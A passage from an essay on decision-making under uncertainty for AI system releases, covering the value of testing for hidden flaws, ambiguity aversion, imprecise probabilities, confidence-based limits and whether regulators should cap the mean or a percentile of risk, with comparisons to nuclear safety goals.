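Suppose the developer can test for the flaw before a one-year release. A perfect test would find it 10% of the time, and the developer would then cancel, because releasing a flawed system would lose an expected $8.5 million net. The other 90% of the time, the developer would release a safe system and gain $1.5 million. The expected gain with the test is $1.35 million, compared with $0.5 million without it, so the test is worth up to $0.85 million.

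For the known system, a test of the rate is worth nothing because the developer already knows the rate. Only a forecast of whether the disaster will happen that year would help. With that forecast, the developer would release either system 99% of the time and gain $1.485 million on average, and so would be willing to pay up to $0.985 million for it. Howard proves that knowing the event in advance is always worth at least as much as knowing the rate.

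The uncertainty alone doesn't make a test valuable. Pearl discusses a patient who has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on the clinic's usual rate. A specialist may want to ask many questions before ordering an invasive examination, and may then order it even if the chance is still 10%, because no further question would change it much. But Pearl notes that if a patient refuses to answer any questions, the doctor doesn't become surer of the 10%. Likewise, if no available test can detect the flaw, the developer is just as uncertain but would gain nothing from testing.

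An imperfect test can also leave the developer less certain than before. The National Academies recommend more research when a decision is hard because of ignorance and time and money allow, but warn that research may uncover new sources of uncertainty. If a suspicious test result raised the chance of a flaw from 10% to 50%, the standard deviation of the yearly risk would grow from 3 to 5 percentage points. The result would still be useful, because the developer would now cancel the release.

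*When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues that describing uncertainty about a probability often has no value, and is never worth doing when someone must take a final action on the information available now. That is correct for the one-year release if the developer can't wait. The argument is weaker for AI systems in general, since most developers can delay a release to run more tests. The case for waiting is strongest when the release can't be undone, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.

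### Folding after the calculation

A follower of Savage can get all these results. The event that matters for a ten-year release is "at least one disaster in ten years", which has a single probability of 6.5%. The developer finds this by averaging the ten-year risks with and without the flaw, not the yearly rates. Similarly, the developer values a test by working out the best action after each possible result and averaging the gains.

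Kaplan and Garrick use the same order. They reduce a family of risk curves to one number by calculating the expected utility of each curve and then averaging over the curves. De Finetti had already proved that the two descriptions are equivalent under broad conditions. If someone thinks the order of safe and disastrous years makes no difference, however long the sequence, their probabilities for whole sequences are an average over fixed but unknown rates, even if they never mention a rate.

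Much of the dispute is therefore about when to fold. Kaplan and Garrick also warn that folding loses much of the information, which is true even when folding is the last step. Someone who receives only the 6.5% can't work out that the risk over 20 years is 8.8%, or see that a test would be worthwhile. This is a good reason to publish the separate results, and it doesn't conflict with Savage's theory. The harder disagreement is about whether a correctly calculated final average should settle the decision.

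### Aversion to ambiguity

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many people make but that break Savage's rules. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. If they acted on single probabilities, they would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the second urn, which is impossible.

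Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) gave this preference a mathematical form. Let Uᵢ be the expected utility of an option if possibility i is true, and μᵢ the probability of that possibility. They rank options by

μ₁φ(U₁) + μ₂φ(U₂) + …,

where φ is a rising curve. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary folding. If φ is concave, possibilities with very low expected utility count for more, and the chooser is averse to ambiguity.

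With φ(U) = −e^(−U/10) and utility in millions of dollars, the known system is still worth $0.5 million for one year. The uncertain system is worth about −$0.09 million, because the 10% chance of an expected loss of $8.5 million now outweighs the rest. A developer with this φ would release the known system and reject the uncertain one, even though both have a 1% chance of disaster.

The best argument for such a preference is that the two 1% figures rest on different evidence. One comes from knowledge of the system, and the other comes partly from a guess about whether it has a flaw. A regulator who decides on behalf of millions of people may reasonably want more protection against a wrong guess than against bad luck.

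Defenders of folding reply that many good reasons for caution belong in the calculation of the outcome. If 100 companies each run a copy of the uncertain system, either all the copies have the flaw or none do. The chance of five or more disasters in a year is then 9.8%, compared with 0.3% for 100 copies of the known system that fail independently. If five disasters together would do more than five times the harm of one, for instance by overwhelming emergency services, the known system has the higher expected utility even without any special aversion to ambiguity.

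This reply explains much of the caution people show about AI systems, since copies of a system share its flaws. It doesn't explain people's choices with Ellsberg's urns, where there is only one bet. For the remaining cases, defenders of folding argue that a chooser who rejects good bets because they are ambiguous will do worse on average over many unrelated decisions. But this is true only if the probabilities assigned to the possibilities are roughly right, which critics doubt.

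### Ranges of probability

Someone who can't justify putting the chance of a flaw at 10% may say only that it is between 2% and 30%. Theories of *imprecise probability* use such ranges, or whole sets of distributions, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do with their priors.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) argues against stopping at a second level of ordinary probabilities. If doubt about a probability calls for a distribution over it, doubt about that distribution calls for another, and so on. If the series ends in a distribution that the analyst treats as certain, it is odd that this one is certain when the ones below it are not. If it ends in doubt that nobody has measured, every expected utility is a range rather than a single number.

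For a one-year release, each percentage point in the chance of a flaw adds $0.1 million to expected losses. The net benefit therefore ranges from $1.3 million at a 2% chance to −$1.5 million at 30%. A rule that recommends release only if it is better throughout this range gives no answer here. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is to cancel.

Several theories use more information than the ends of the range. *Decision making with unreliable probabilities* (1983) adds a measure of how reliable each distribution in the set is, so the decision maker can disregard the least reliable ones. Nau, in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, asks the decision maker for lower and upper probabilities and a degree of confidence in each. Both improve on a bare range, but they require more numbers from a decision maker who was already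 reluctant to give a single probability.

The ends of the range are hard to justify too. Someone who hesitates over 10% can't easily explain why the upper limit is 30% instead of 35%. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, writes that people often invoke "deep uncertainty" to prevent any quantification. They usually trace the idea to the economist Frank Knight, but according to Cooke, Knight meant subjective probability and hoped for a scientific way to measure it.

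A more serious objection is that using ranges can give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and an unrelated event has an unknown probability q, anywhere from 0 to 100%. Someone then learns only whether the statements "the coin shows heads" and "the event happened" match, meaning that both are true or both are false. If they match, the probability of heads becomes q, and if they don't, it becomes 1 − q. Either way, the probability of heads goes from exactly 50% to anywhere from 0 to 100%. A person who follows the worst-case rule would have accepted a favourable bet on heads before hearing this but would refuse it afterwards, whatever they heard, so they would even pay not to be told.

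Engineers disagree about how far to rely on ordinary probability. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes an emerging view that ordinary probability is right for chance but that ignorance may need another method. Kutej and Rass (2026) collected about 370 candidate publications for their review, *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, and found that probabilistic methods still predominate. They treat imprecise probability as a complement to the methods in common use.

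Ranges are probably most useful for deciding whether to investigate. With a 2% chance of a flaw, a perfect test is worth $0.17 million. Its value rises to about $1.3 million at 15%, where the developer would be indifferent about release, and falls to $1.05 million at 30%. A test that costs $0.1 million is therefore worth buying at any probability in the range, even though the range doesn't settle whether to release.

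### Limits at a stated confidence

Regulators often avoid choosing a prior by setting both a limit and a confidence level. A rule might require 95% confidence that a system's success rate at some dangerous task is below 1%. A developer would satisfy this rule if its system failed in all of 299 independent attempts.

This approach lets the regulator control one kind of error without trusting anyone's prior. At most 5% of the systems above the limit will pass. This is valuable when the developer knows the most about a system and has an interest in making it look safe.

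The rule controls only one kind of error, which is passing a system whose true rate is above the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.5% meets the limit but has only a 22% chance of passing, which requires failing all 299 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, the rule could allow up to four successes, and the same system would pass 44% of the time. The rule is also as likely to pass a system just above the limit whether success at the task would cost a thousand dollars or a billion. A defender of folding would say that the choice of 95% rests on an unstated judgement about costs, and that regulators would do better to state those costs.

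One weakness of an expected-cost calculation is that it needs a probability that the system is dangerous, which in practice the developer may supply. If the developer of the uncertain system persuaded a regulator that the chance of a flaw was 1% instead of 10%, the mean yearly risk would fall to 0.1% without any testing. The best argument for confidence limits is therefore about who chooses the numbers. It doesn't show that a person deciding with their own honest probabilities should use anything except the mean outcome.

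### Mean, percentile and worst-case limits

A regulator who does accept a distribution over the yearly risk can apply a limit to the distribution's mean, to an upper percentile or to the worst rate that seems plausible. The table uses a limit of 2% a year and adds a third system, which has a 4% chance of a flaw that makes its yearly risk 25% and is safe without the flaw.

| Limit applies to | Known system | 10% chance of a 10% rate | 4% chance of a 25% rate |
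|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1%, passes | 1%, passes | 1%, passes |
| 95th percentile | 1%, passes | 10%, fails | 0%, passes |
| Worst plausible rate | 1%, passes | 10%, fails | 25%, fails |

The system with the worst possible flaw passes the percentile limit because the flaw has a probability below 5%. Percentiles don't reflect anything beyond the chosen point, so they are a poor guide to rare disasters. The mean includes such cases and can be the stricter limit.

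Suppose the uncertainty about a very small rate is lognormal, so the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean is only 2.7 times the median. If the 95th percentile is a thousand times the median, the mean is about 6,700 times the median, but it then depends almost entirely on the far tail of the curve, which nobody can check.

Percentile limits can also be stricter than they look if analysts apply them to every input. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of four independent, equally uncertain lognormal factors gives roughly the 99.95th percentile of their product. The National Academies' *Environmental Cleanup at Navy Facilities* (1999) recommends a formal analysis of uncertainty partly so that decision-makers and the public can see how conservative an estimate is. Such an analysis also shows where more data would reduce the uncertainty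 most.

Nuclear regulators in the United States chose to apply their safety goals to the mean of the risk distribution. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a policy that the risk of cancer death from running reactors should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. A staff paper, NRC (1999), explains that using the mean allows for uncertainty implicitly, and adds that the agency's guidance also stresses uncertainty about models and about whether an analysis is complete. Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, says that the policy influenced regulatory actions even though it was not a regulation, mainly through guidelines for deciding on changes to existing plants.

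Reactor regulation had other protections besides the mean. An advisory committee told the NRC that it also needed a policy on risk limits for individual plants and on *defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection, to deal with uncertainty in the risk assessments. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied likewise require firm guarantees against unacceptable events as well as estimates of probability. For AI, they suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset thresholds. They concede that firm guarantees are hard to give for systems with such opaque workings. The choice of statistic for the threshold therefore matters more for AI than it did for reactors, where other safeguards could make up for a poor estimate.

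The choice also affects whether developers want to test. Under a 2% limit on the mean, the uncertain system passes without a test. Testing can then only reduce its chance of release, because a perfect test has a 10% chance of revealing the flaw and preventing release. If other people would bear the cost of a disaster, a free test is worth $0.85 million to society but costs the developer $0.15 million in expected benefits. If the limit were 0.5%, the untested system would fail, and a test would give the developer a 90% chance of approval. Under a limit on the mean, developers therefore gain from testing only when the untested system is above the limit. The mean after a test equals, on average, the mean before it, so a developer can't expect testing alone to lower it.

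A limit on the 95th percentile or the worst plausible rate gives the developer of the uncertain system a good reason to test even at 2%. The third system already passes the percentile limit, so its developer has such a reason only under the worst-case limit, and only if a test could rule out the worst case. If regulators will always consider it possible that some elicitation method remains undiscovered, no test can satisfy them, and the developer may as well not pay for one.

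Under a limit on the mean, regulators can correct the incentive by requiring developers to run the test and publish its result. They also have to specify how hard the developer must try. Under a confidence limit, 299 failed attempts with a weak prompt count as much as 299 with the best available prompt, and the weak prompt is more likely to produce them. A developer who wants approval will choose the weak prompt unless the rule specifies the tools, budget and quality of elicitation required.

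Any fixed limit also ignores the benefits of taking the risk and the alternatives to it. Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk can be judged acceptable without considering both. If the developer could remove the uncertain system's flaw for $10,000, releasing the system unrepaired would be a mistake even though its mean risk is within the limit.
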